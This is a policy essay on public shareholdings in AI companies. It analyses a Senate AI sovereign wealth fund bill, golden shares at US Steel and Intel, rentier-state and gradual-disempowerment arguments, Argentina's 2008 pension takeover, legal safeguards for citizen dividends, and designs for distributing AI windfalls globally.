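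Founders often keep control through supervoting shares, which typically carry ten votes each. If a company's founders own 10 million of these shares and outside investors own 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each, the founders have 100 million votes and the investors have 90 million.

A public fund now buys half of the ordinary shares. It receives 45% of every dividend but has only 24% of the votes. The founders receive 10% of the dividends but have 53% of the votes, so they can outvote the fund and all other investors combined. If the fund swapped its shares for non-voting ones, its income would stay the same, but the founders' share of the votes would rise to 69%.

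| What the fund holds | Fund's share of dividends | Fund's share of votes | Founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million ordinary shares, bought from investors | 45% | 24% | 53% |
| The same shares, without votes | 45% | None | 69% |
| 100 million new ordinary shares | 50% | 34% | 34% |
| New shares equal to half of each class | 50% | 50% | 26% |

The last row shows the method in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make a company match every class of share it has issued. If the bill required only ordinary shares, the founders in this example would have as many votes as the government despite holding a tenth as many shares.

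### Why the windfall report left control alone

O'Keefe and colleagues made the shares in their windfall clause non-voting to avoid legal problems that come with transferring large stakes. They discuss some obstacles to public control that apply to the Sovereign Automation Fund, which would have given voting rights to its members, perhaps everyone in the world. Directors could fight such a fund with a poison pill, a rule that lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one owner passes a set threshold. Thresholds of 10% to 15% are common, far below what the fund would need for meaningful control. Owning and managing large stakes in several competing AI companies could also attract antitrust scrutiny. Alphabet's share structure made it impossible to buy a meaningful stake in the company.

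O'Keefe and colleagues were sympathetic to the view that everyone should have a say in how a technology as powerful as advanced AI is used. They conceded that their clause would leave AI companies under private control, and said they had focused on who should benefit from the technology because the question of who should control it was harder. This was probably the right choice for a voluntary contract, since few founders would sign away control of their company. Holders of non-voting shares would still have some protection, because directors owe them the same duties they owe other shareholders. These holders could sue if managers looted the company, but not because it had released a dangerous product that made money.

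### How the Senate bill would use its votes

Under the Senate bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate members from lists written by two congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

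If the new Democratic-majority Congress passed the bill, President Trump would have to pick from lists written by his opponents. The bill sets no minimum length for these lists, so one could contain a single name. It also gives all members five-year terms without staggering them, so one president could replace most of the commission at once. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the Supreme Court has been weakening such protections since 2020, and a president who wanted to direct the votes might fire members who disagreed.

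The commission would put its own representatives on each company's board. Directors normally have to pursue the company's interests, and shareholders can sue them if they don't. The bill would let the fund's representatives put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. This improves on an ordinary public shareholding, under which a director who delayed a profitable model on safety grounds would risk a lawsuit.

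The bill leaves it unclear how many directors the fund would have. Senator Sanders has promised "equal representation" on each board, but under the bill the commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow. Under the usual American rules, whoever has the most votes wins every seat. Some private shareholders never vote, so a fund with half of the votes could probably choose the entire board.

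If the fund took only half the board seats, it could block decisions more easily than it could force them. A board that splits evenly can't approve a merger, but it can't order the chief executive to delay a model's release either. The fund could then stop a release only if the company's rules already required the board's approval.

The largest AI developers would be difficult cases because ordinary shareholders don't choose most of their directors. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. If these powers are attached to special classes of shares, the fund would receive half of each class. The bill doesn't specify how the fund and the existing holder would then choose directors together.

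The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competing companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, since the fund's representatives would have the same goals at every company. The ban could also defeat one of the bill's purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says Americans must be able to slow AI down, but if the commission delayed a release at only one company, that company would lose customers to its rivals, and delaying releases at all of them would arguably count as coordination. An ordinary safety law that applied to every company would avoid this problem.

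### One share in US Steel and a tenth of Intel

The US government has far more control over US Steel, in which it owns one share, than over Intel, in which it acquired a 9.9% stake. It received the US Steel share, known as a golden share, when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel. The government can't sell the share and receives no money from it, according to the law firm Cravath. But US Steel needs the government's consent for nearly a dozen kinds of decision, The Spokesman-Review reports. These include closing plants, moving jobs abroad and buying competitors, according to PublicSource, which reports that the government may also appoint an independent director. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the administration threatened to use its veto.

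Nippon Steel wanted the golden share to expire after three or four years, but American officials insisted on making it permanent. An AI company's charter could contain a similar list, covering the release of a new model, a sale of the company or the transfer of its models abroad. The government wouldn't need a right to the profits.

Much depends on who holds the veto. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that US Steel's charter requires written consent from Trump or his chosen representative while he is president, after which the power passes to federal agencies. One politician can therefore approve or block the company's plans without a vote in Congress. David Plotinsky, who used to lead the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies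 it reviews.

Intel's managers gave up much less. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board, "with limited exceptions". This makes the managers more secure, because with 9.9% of the shares committed to the board, its opponents would need about 55.5% of the rest to win a majority. According to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*, Intel warned investors that the government's stake reduced other shareholders' voting power.

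The government also gave up rights it had under its earlier grants to Intel. BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel* reports that the deal removed the terms on profit-sharing and on taking money back. Particle.news' *U.S. Takes 10% Intel Stake by Converting CHIPS Grants* adds that the deal also removed conditions on labour and share buybacks. Taxpayers have made a large paper profit on the shares, but the original grants were a better way to influence Intel.

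Norway's oil fund can vote as it likes, but its rules limit it to 10% of the votes in any company, and it usually holds much less. In November 2025 it voted its roughly 1% of Tesla against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor. The fund publishes its votes in advance, which may persuade other investors. Small shareholders sometimes win by persuading others. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and won three board seats because large funds supported it. The same campaign would fail at a company where the founders had most of the votes.

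### Should the public want control?

The best argument for Senator Sanders's plan is that owners can act sooner than regulators. Congress usually learns about a new AI system when everyone else does, and may take years to pass a law about it. A director can see the plans beforehand and object without proving that anyone has broken the law. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public needed "a significant seat at the table", and that his plan and the 5% offer were "two very different things" (Newsday (2026)). He is right about the difference, since in the example above a fund that bought 5% of the company in ordinary shares would have 2.6% of the votes.

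Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier agree that a few very rich people should not decide the future of AI. But in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that public ownership would give the government the same interests as the companies. If a rise in Nvidia's share price enriched the fund, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. The government would then have reasons to relax regulation, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it helped them.

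They would use separate policies to share the gains from AI and to influence the technology. A tax would share the gains, and they mention proposals to tax the energy that data centres use or the tokens that models process. To influence the technology, they propose an AI Public Option, in which public institutions build and run their own models. Private companies would have to match or beat these models to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that public servants and university researchers trained on a public supercomputer with appropriately licensed data. They admit that it can't compete with the best commercial models on performance, but consider it far better on transparency and respect for copyright.

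A public model has one advantage over a shareholding. No company can take it away, so a hospital or a court could use it without depending on OpenAI. But a public model puts pressure on a company only if customers are willing to switch. If a dominant company's model could do the work of a thousand engineers and the public one could do the work of ten, few businesses would switch for greater transparency. A public model also would not stop a private company from releasing something dangerous.

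David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, worries instead that the government would have too much control. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Sacks warned nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. A government that controlled the main AI systems could use them to watch people, rewrite history, and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. Sacks expected conservatives to be among the victims, and Axios attributed part of his objection to what Democrats might do with the shares.

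The danger exists whichever party is in power. A government that wants to restrict speech by law has to pass the law in public and defend it in court, but a director can ask an executive in a private meeting to change how a model answers political questions. The Senate bill would make the commission publish its votes every quarter, but most of what directors do never comes to a shareholder vote.

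Governments can also put pressure on companies without owning shares. *Beyond Ownership*, a legal study of Chinese state capitalism, argues that the Chinese state influences companies mainly by regulating them, even when it owns them. The US government was delaying the release of AI models before it owned any part of the companies that made them. Refusing public shareholdings would therefore not prevent the fusion that Sacks fears, although large voting stakes would probably make it easier.

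### Do governments go easy on companies they own?

A government with AI shares would lose money when it regulated AI companies strictly. Suppose a new safety rule cut the value of every large AI company by 10%. The $7 trillion fund that the Senate bill is meant to create would lose $700 billion, and an annual payout of 5% of the fund would fall by about $104 per American. With 5% stakes in the same companies, the fund would lose $70 billion and the payout would fall by about $10. Most voters would hardly notice a $10 cut, but a politician would think hard before cutting the payout by $104 for every voter and child.

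Research on other industries suggests that the conflict of interest is real, though its size varies:

- Bortolotti, Cambini and Rondi (2013), in *Reluctant regulation*, studied European utilities listed on stock exchanges from 1994 to 2005. Among companies with an independent regulator, those with more state ownership tended to have higher market values, mostly in countries where little constrained the government's power. One explanation is that politicians there leaned on regulators to help state-owned companies.
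- *Regulation and state ownership* looked at European telecoms from 2000 to 2004, and found only weak evidence that regulators set more favourable connection prices for companies with public owners.
- Schmidt, Tafti and Mang examined how Germany distributed stimulus money to hospitals in 2009. They found that publicly owned hospitals got favourable treatment even though the law required neutrality, according to 190researchblog's *How state ownership biases government support*.
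- *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024), an OECD report, found that state enterprises received relatively more subsidies than private competitors. In manufacturing, they still tended to perform worse financially.

The German study is the most worrying for the Senate bill because it suggests that a legal duty to be fair may not be enough. The OECD's finding is harder to interpret, since governments often own companies that are already struggling or that provide unprofitable services. The utilities result is encouraging in that it implies strong courts and legislatures can limit the favouritism. None of these industries is much like AI.

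Pargendler's *State Ownership and Corporate Governance* draws on the history of the United States, Brazil, China and Europe to show that when a state owns shares, it may write company law to suit itself at the expense of other investors. The Senate bill does this openly by exempting the fund's directors from lawsuits.

Intel is a recent American example of a government helping a company it partly owns. In CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby recounts press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked other technology leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook, to consider Intel when they needed chips. Apple reportedly agreed to have Intel make some of its chips after the administration pressed it to during tariff talks (eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026)). The government was trying to strengthen American chip-making well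 before it owned any of Intel, so it might have done this anyway. But Intel's competitors now have to deal with a government that has a financial interest in Intel's success.

### What OpenAI might get for 5%

The AI companies may want this kind of help too, which is why Ethan Zuckerman sees OpenAI's offer as insurance. In a column for Prospect, he argues that Altman might consider that insurance a bargain at 5% of the company, and suggests that the fund might be best understood as a bribe.

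This is plausible because the stake is small. After giving away 5% of OpenAI, the existing shareholders would own 95%, so they would break even if the government's goodwill raised the company's value by 5.3%. An earlier release date for a major model, or a few large contracts, might be enough. Under the Senate bill, the company's value would have to double for them to break even, which goodwill is unlikely to achieve.

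The timing also fits. Tom's Hardware points out that news of the offer came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval. Anthropic had just regained permission to offer two models that American export controls had kept offline for most of June. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mallaby argues that investors would find OpenAI more attractive if they expected the government to bring it business.

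But Altman first suggested a government stake in early 2025, so the delay to GPT-5.6 can't have been the original reason. A company can also want both to share its wealth and to please the president. The terms it offered would show which mattered more. If OpenAI wanted only to share its wealth, it could give non-voting shares to an independent fund and ask for nothing in return, though the government would still have an interest in a higher share price.

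A tax would not entirely remove the conflict of interest either. Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But the oil companies in Norway's fund are all foreign. The government's interest in Norwegian oil comes mostly from taxes and from stakes it owns outside the fund. A government that relied on taxes from AI would have a similar reason to keep the industry growing. Shares create a more immediate conflict, because their price falls on the day the government announces a strict rule, while tax revenue falls only if profits do.

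### When a stake restrains a dominant company

A public shareholding can effectively restrain a company that leads its market but obeys the courts, if it comes with a veto or enough votes and the holder is willing to lose money by using them. The easiest way to meet the last condition is to give control and income to different bodies. A safety regulator could hold a golden share that pays no dividends but carries a veto over a short list of dangerous decisions, while a separate fund held non-voting shares and paid out the dividends. The politicians who appointed the regulator would still want large dividends, so the regulator would need long terms and protection from dismissal.

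Non-voting shares alone, or a small stake in a company that its founders control, will bring the public money but no power over the company. Money may be all a fund needs if ordinary laws make the company operate safely. The government starts to depend on the company when the shares are a large part of the fund and the government has promised the income to voters. Norway limits this risk by investing in thousands of foreign companies, which a fund holding only American AI shares could not do.

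A company strong enough to shape the laws could weaken the public's voting power without cutting its dividends. It might move its legal home to a state whose rules favour managers, which normally requires a majority of shareholder votes. A fund with half the votes could block the move, but one with 5% could not. The company could also lobby Congress to make the fund's shares non-voting, and offer a higher dividend in return. Many citizens would probably accept, since they would see the larger payment every year and might never notice the lost vote.

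If no court can enforce the law against the company, its managers can ignore the shareholders, the board and the golden share. The public would then have influence only if it controlled something the managers still needed, such as electricity, chips or the cooperation of their staff.

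## What would keep a government paying its citizens from an AI fund?

A company beyond the reach of the law would still have to listen to anyone who controlled something it needed, and so would a government. Political scientists have long argued that a government treats its citizens better when it needs their money and cooperation, and a government with a large AI fund might need less of both.

### The rentier-state argument

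A rentier state gets much of its income from rents, meaning the money an owner earns from a scarce resource, such as an oil field, over and above the cost of producing it. The argument about such states has four steps:

1. A government without rents has to tax its people, which is hard to do without their cooperation.
2. People who pay taxes demand a say in how the government spends them. Historians trace the growth of representative government in England and France partly to kings who needed money.
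3. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so fewer people make that demand. It can also buy off possible opponents with jobs and favours, and spend more on police and soldiers to deal with the rest.
4. The government therefore stays in power without becoming accountable. It may still be generous, but its people can't insist on it.

The second step is disputed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

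Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 by comparing each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its fuel exports five years earlier as a share of its economy. The test allowed for differences in income, religion and past democracy. A country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. The effect was largest in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

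Ross also found some support for the step about taxes. Countries that raised 10 percentage points more of their revenue from ordinary personal and business taxes scored about 0.2 points higher. But this effect faded within two or three years and accounted for only about a sixth of the harm from oil.

Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. Researchers can instead compare each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. When Ross did this, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported only in a footnote.

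Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison to make the strongest challenge to the theory. Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They concluded that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and found that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate as those without. After 1980, those without became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over their oil industries from foreign companies, which had kept most of the rents.

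That explanation is awkward for supporters of an AI wealth fund. Oil seems to have become politically harmful when its profits moved from companies to the state, and a fund is meant to move AI profits the same way.

Later research supports a narrower claim than the original. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies that found a clear negative effect of oil on democracy. The evidence is strongest that oil helps dictatorships survive, while studies of existing democracies have mixed results. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes research on 740 giant oil and gas fields, which found that discoveries helped leaders keep power only where democracy was weak. Some researchers still doubt the whole theory, and O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust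 long-run effect on three common measures of democracy and civil rights.

Laura Paler tested the step about taxes most directly, in an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Ross reports that villagers who received a "taxation" treatment went on to monitor public officials more closely, while those who received a "windfall" treatment did not. This suggests that people watch public money more carefully when they think of it as their own, but it doesn't show that a government would then give them what they wanted.

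### Why Norway and Alaska are weak precedents

Norway had been a stable democracy for over sixty years when it found oil, and Alaska already had an elected legislature and was subject to federal courts. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

The two funds show that a working democracy can manage resource wealth for decades. They aren't evidence that a fund would improve a bad government. A country that set up an AI fund while its courts and elections worked would start in Norway's position, which is encouraging, but those institutions could later weaken.

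Oil also only partly reduced the Norwegian state's need for its people. It supplies about 30% of government revenue, so the state still needs workers to pay most of the rest, and it needs people to teach in its schools and serve in its army. Neither Norway's experience nor Alaska's shows how a democracy would behave if it could do without nearly all its people.

### If the state no longer needs workers or soldiers

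*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the rentier-state argument from taxes to everything a state needs from people. Governments need workers to produce taxable income, soldiers and police to keep order, and officials to apply the law. Even a dictator needs security forces, whose members can refuse orders.

AI could weaken all of these ties at once. A strike works because production stops, and a tax revolt because the government runs short of money. Mass refusal works because soldiers won't fire on a crowd, or because there are too many people to arrest. If AI systems did the work, generated the taxable profits and operated the weapons, none of these tactics would put much pressure on the state. Better surveillance might also let it stop protests before they began. Elections could continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

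Kulveit and colleagues apply this to redistribution, arguing that if people lived on state payments instead of paying taxes, they would lose a source of influence over the government, and "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans." A citizens' dividend could therefore make people less secure even while it made them richer.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar case in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025). They argue that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a ruler's hold on power. If AI replaces human labour, the first reason disappears, and with it the incentive to pay for schools or a welfare state. They expect this to be worse than the resource curse in oil states because an oil industry needs some workers and eventually runs out of oil. As a warning sign, they suggest watching whether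 company taxes, which made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, climb towards the 75% share that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

A comparison of two oil states, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, shows why the second reason matters. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

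*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, concludes that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. It uses the oil evidence carelessly, describing most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. It also doesn't explain what would stop a government that no longer needed its citizens from repealing the tax, or from collecting it without sharing the money.

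The best reply is that people in a democracy have power because they vote, whether or not they pay much tax. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet parties compete hard for their support. As long as elections decide who governs, losing the tax connection might matter less than the rentier-state argument suggests. But elections decide this only if the losers leave office, and someone has to remove those who refuse. So the part of the AI argument about soldiers and police matters more than the part about taxes.

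AI also differs from oil because its owners face competitors who keep building better or cheaper systems, so no government could count on one company's model for steady income as it can on an oil field. That might stop the state from living comfortably off AI revenue, but it could also make the state more anxious to please AI companies, which wouldn't help citizens.

Refusing to set up a fund wouldn't avoid the problem. The $350 billion a year that Sanders's fund is supposed to pay out is only about 7% of US federal revenue, most of which comes from taxes on people's income and wages. If AI destroyed those wages, the government would have to rely on taxes from AI companies whether or not it had a fund. The argument supports protecting elections and courts, but it gives little reason to leave all the profits with private shareholders.

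How worried to be depends on what a state would do if it no longer needed human workers and soldiers. Researchers have measured the connection between oil and long-lasting dictatorships, and Paler's experiment measured one effect of taxation on villagers, but no state has ever been able to do without human workers and soldiers, so any answer is a prediction from incentives. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AI as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that would be very bad. That seems fair for a country with strong institutions today, though the risk would grow with each job the state handed from people to machines.

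### How Argentina took over its citizens' pension accounts

Governments have overridden people's claims to money before. From 1994, many Argentine workers saved for retirement in individual accounts run by private companies. By October 2008, 9.5 million people, roughly a quarter of the population, held about $30 billion in these accounts, according to PBS's *The Empty ATM* (2008). That month President Cristina Fernández proposed to abolish them.

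The Senate approved the plan by 46 votes to 18 on 20 November, according to an American embassy report in WikiLeaks' *Cable 08BUENOSAIRES1680* (2008), and the law took effect as soon as the government published it. Article 7 of the Government of Argentina's *Ley 26425 Sistema Integrado Previsional Argentino* transferred the accounts' assets to the state social security agency "in kind", meaning the shares and bonds themselves.

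The government had some good reasons. In the critical study *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina* (2009), Mesa-Lago, an economist who had long criticized private accounts, mentions high fees and a falling share of workers with coverage. The financial crisis had cut the value of the investments by 40% that year, and the law promised savers a state pension at least as good as the one they were giving up. But Mesa-Lago also reports that the government had $23 billion of debt to repay over the next two years, falling tax revenue from exports, and no access to credit.

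Savers now had a promise from the state instead of property, and the state had a lot of freedom in how it kept that promise. The law reserved the money for pensions, but it also required the agency to support economic development and banned investment abroad. The executive appointed all 13 members of the council that monitored the fund, on the recommendation of unions, employers and other groups. A congressional committee could supervise the agency but couldn't make it obey. Even before the takeover, the state's pension reserve had 68% of its money in government debt and other public investments. Government bonds were reportedly earning less than 9% a year while inflation was 25%.

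These savers had a better claim than any Alaskan has to a dividend. They were named individuals with assets in their own accounts, in a country with working courts. But their claim failed the last question of the four-part test, because a majority in Congress could change the rules. During the 2001 crisis, according to Project Syndicate, the government had already forced the pension funds to accept later repayment of the public debt they held, which made up more than 60% of their investments, and had converted that debt into pesos.

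### When voters defended a payment

In September 1999 Alaska was short of money because oil was cheap, and its leaders asked voters whether the state could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on public services. About 83% said no. The vote was advisory, but politicians kept following the dividend formula until Governor Walker's veto in 2016.

Swiss voters blocked a pension cut in a binding referendum in March 2010. Parliament had decided to lower the minimum rate at which workplace pension funds turn savings into a yearly pension, from 6.8% to 6.4%. Someone who retired with 100,000 francs would have received 6,400 francs a year instead of 6,800. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 73% of voters rejected the cut.

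Argentines could vote too, but in 2011 they re-elected Fernández with 54% of the vote. One likely reason is that existing pensioners kept receiving their money, while younger savers lost an account they couldn't have touched for decades. People seem to defend a payment harder when they already receive it. This favours a fund that pays a visible dividend every year over one that pays nothing until retirement.

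Sending everyone a cheque gives millions of people a reason to examine the government's accounts, which they lack when it spends its oil money on palaces and police. The rentier-state argument tends to overlook this effect. Todd Moss, a development economist, has proposed that oil-rich countries pay the money to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that people keep the habits of taxpayers. An AI fund could do the same. The Indonesian experiment suggests that if the government sent people $1,000 and then taxed $300 of it back, they might watch more closely what happened to the $300, even though the process would look wasteful.

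### Safeguards against the state

Legal protection can make it harder for a government to stop paying, but it always depends on somebody obeying the law.

| Safeguard | Who would have to obey | What a government that controlled the courts and police could do |
|---|---|---|
| A right to payment in the constitution | Legislators, judges and treasury officials | Appoint judges who interpret the right away, or ignore their rulings |
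| Automatic payment | The officials and banks that send the money | Order them to stop, or to leave out its opponents |
| Accounts or shares owned by individuals | The companies that keep the records of ownership | Order them to record the state as the owner |
| Independent trustees | Ministers, who must leave them in office, and the banks that hold the assets | Dismiss or arrest the trustees and appoint its own |
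| Assets held abroad | Foreign banks, courts and governments | Demand the assets as their legal owner, or put pressure on trustees who live at home |

A constitutional guarantee of the payments would have to be precise. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the state supreme court ruled in 2017 that it gives nobody a right to the dividend. A clause that promised only "a dividend" would allow a payment of one dollar, so it would need to include the payment formula and let residents sue. Vague language can even help a government justify ending a program. According to an official note in the Government of Argentina's *Ley Nacional del Sistema Integrado de Jubilaciones y Pensiones* (1993), the 2008 law abolished private pension accounts to fulfil the constitution's guarantee of social security.

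A party with a large enough majority can also change the constitution first. In 2010 Hungary's governing party, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, restricted the constitutional court's power to review tax and budget laws. It then pressed about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state, and threatened that those who refused would stop earning a state pension. Almost all of the savers complied. A requirement for a popular vote on constitutional changes, such as Alaska's, would have been harder to meet.

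Automatic payments continue even when politicians can't agree. The United States pays Social Security pensions without an annual vote, whereas Alaska's dividend needs a new decision every year. But Congress can still cut those pensions by passing a law, because the Supreme Court held in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to them. A rule that pays every resident the same amount also makes it harder to punish a critic quietly, because the government would have to break the rule openly to reduce one person's payment.

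Giving people shares of their own makes them owners instead of recipients, but many may sell. Starting in 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold theirs cheaply. A fund could forbid sales, as retirement accounts usually do. But such a ban requires a central record of who owns what, which a government can take over with a single law, as Argentina did. Accounts spread among many institutions, some of them foreign, would be harder to seize.

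Trustees are most useful when a government wants to take money from the fund improperly but still obeys judges. They can refuse an improper transfer, publish the request and go to court. To do this, they need long terms that end in different years, and several bodies should appoint them, so that the winner of one election can't replace them all. Argentina's council didn't have this independence.

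Assets held abroad are the only safeguard here that has worked against someone who controlled the whole country. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it captured the ministries and the central bank but not the investments that Kuwait managed from London. The government in exile used them to support Kuwaitis who had fled. The safeguard worked because other countries refused to recognise the invaders as Kuwait's government.

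A government that turned against its own people would usually still be the recognised owner of its fund. Other countries might freeze the assets, as they did with Libya's in 2011, but a freeze only stops the ruler from spending the money. Years later, most of Libya's money was still frozen, and Libyans had not received it. Foreign courts are also reluctant to let claimants seize a state's property. After Argentina's government took over pension funds, investors with unpaid Argentine bonds persuaded a New York judge to freeze the funds' American assets. An appeals court lifted the freeze in 2009, because US law protects a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commercial activity in the United States.

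To get round this, a country could give the fund's assets to a foreign trust that named its residents as the beneficiaries. The trust would then own the assets instead of the state, and could pay people directly. This would work best for a small country that owned shares in foreign companies. It would give little protection to an American fund that held American AI shares, because wherever the trust was based, Congress could still tax the companies or cancel or dilute the shares.

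All five safeguards depend on people who can refuse an unlawful order, such as a treasury official told to stop the payments or a police officer sent to arrest a trustee. If AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems would face no such refusals. A country that wanted its dividend to last would have good reason to reserve some posts for humans by law, above all in the courts, police and army, even when machines could do the work more cheaply. That law would be easier to pass while the government still depended on people to do those jobs.

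## Could people outside the company's home country claim a share?

Norway's fund pays for Norwegian public services, Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans, and the American AI wealth funds that Sanders and OpenAI have proposed would pay Americans. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. O'Keefe and colleagues meant the windfall clause to include them, but people abroad would have no vote in the country whose courts and laws govern the company.

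### Why pay people abroad?

AI could hurt poor countries that have no AI companies to tax. Many countries have grown richer by making goods with cheap labour, and O'Keefe and colleagues warned that automation could stop others from doing the same. If workers in rich countries also lost their wages, they would buy fewer imports. National taxes on AI would do little to make up for this, because governments spend most of what they raise on their own citizens, so the winning company's home country would keep most of the gain.

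They also argued that a dollar usually does more good in a poor country, and that governments are reluctant to spend it there. The distributor could pass the money on to governments if they turned out to spend it better than charities.

O'Keefe and colleagues called global distribution a sensible default but expected political obstacles. People in rich countries might object to receiving nothing, so the clause could set aside an amount for projects in every country, perhaps in proportion to population. The company's home government is probably a bigger obstacle. If everyone in the world received an equal payment from an American company, about 96% of the money would leave the United States each year, and a Congress short of tax revenue would have a reason to take it first.

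### Three designs for a global distributor

The 2020 report sketched three possible distributors, which firms could also combine.

| Sketch | Where the money goes | Who decides | What a person abroad could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | From the firm to the fund, then as grants to projects that improve welfare | Managers with expertise in fields such as public health and economics | Nothing directly |
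| Windfall Trust | From the firm to a trust, then to everyone alive, or every adult | Trustees, following the terms of the trust | An equal share |
| AI for Good Fund | From the firm to an oversight body, then to specialist teams called pods | The oversight body divides the money, and each pod spends its part | Nothing directly |

Most of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund's safeguards are meant to stop any one government from capturing it. The managers would come from and work in different countries. Several would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country or the one they worked in. The fund could also cap each grant to limit the losses one corrupt manager could cause.

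The Windfall Trust is the only proposal that would give people abroad a right of their own, because its beneficiaries could take the trustees to court. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several such trusts in different countries, so that the firm could stop paying any trust that a government seized. They left open how a trust with billions of beneficiaries would work. About 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account, which would make them harder to pay. Few people would hire a lawyer over a small yearly payment, so someone would need the power to sue on everyone's behalf.

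The AI for Good Fund would pay for uses of AI that advance the United Nations' development goals, with pods for areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on its oversight body. The firm could deduct donated services, such as computing time, from what it owed, though O'Keefe and colleagues would allow this only when a pod asked for the service. Even then, if the firm valued computing time at its list price, it could settle much of its bill with something that cost it very little.

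### How far $488 billion would go

In the report's example, a firm with profits of $5 trillion owes $488 billion for the year, in 2010 dollars. The table divides that sum among today's population.

| Who shares the money | Number of people | Each person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 8.2 billion | $60 |
| Americans only | 335 million | $1,457 |
| People in extreme poverty | About 800 million | $610 |

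An American would receive about 24 times as much from a national scheme as from a global one, which helps explain why politicians propose national schemes. An extra $610 would make a large difference to someone living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, so a global scheme looks much more useful if it pays the poorest first.

O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving every state an equal share. Each of the 193 UN members would get about $2.5 billion, or roughly $250,000 per person in Tuvalu and $1.70 per person in India.

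### The organisation called the Windfall Trust

A nonprofit now uses the name Windfall Trust, but it isn't the trust in the 2020 sketch. It doesn't collect money from AI companies or pay anyone a dividend.

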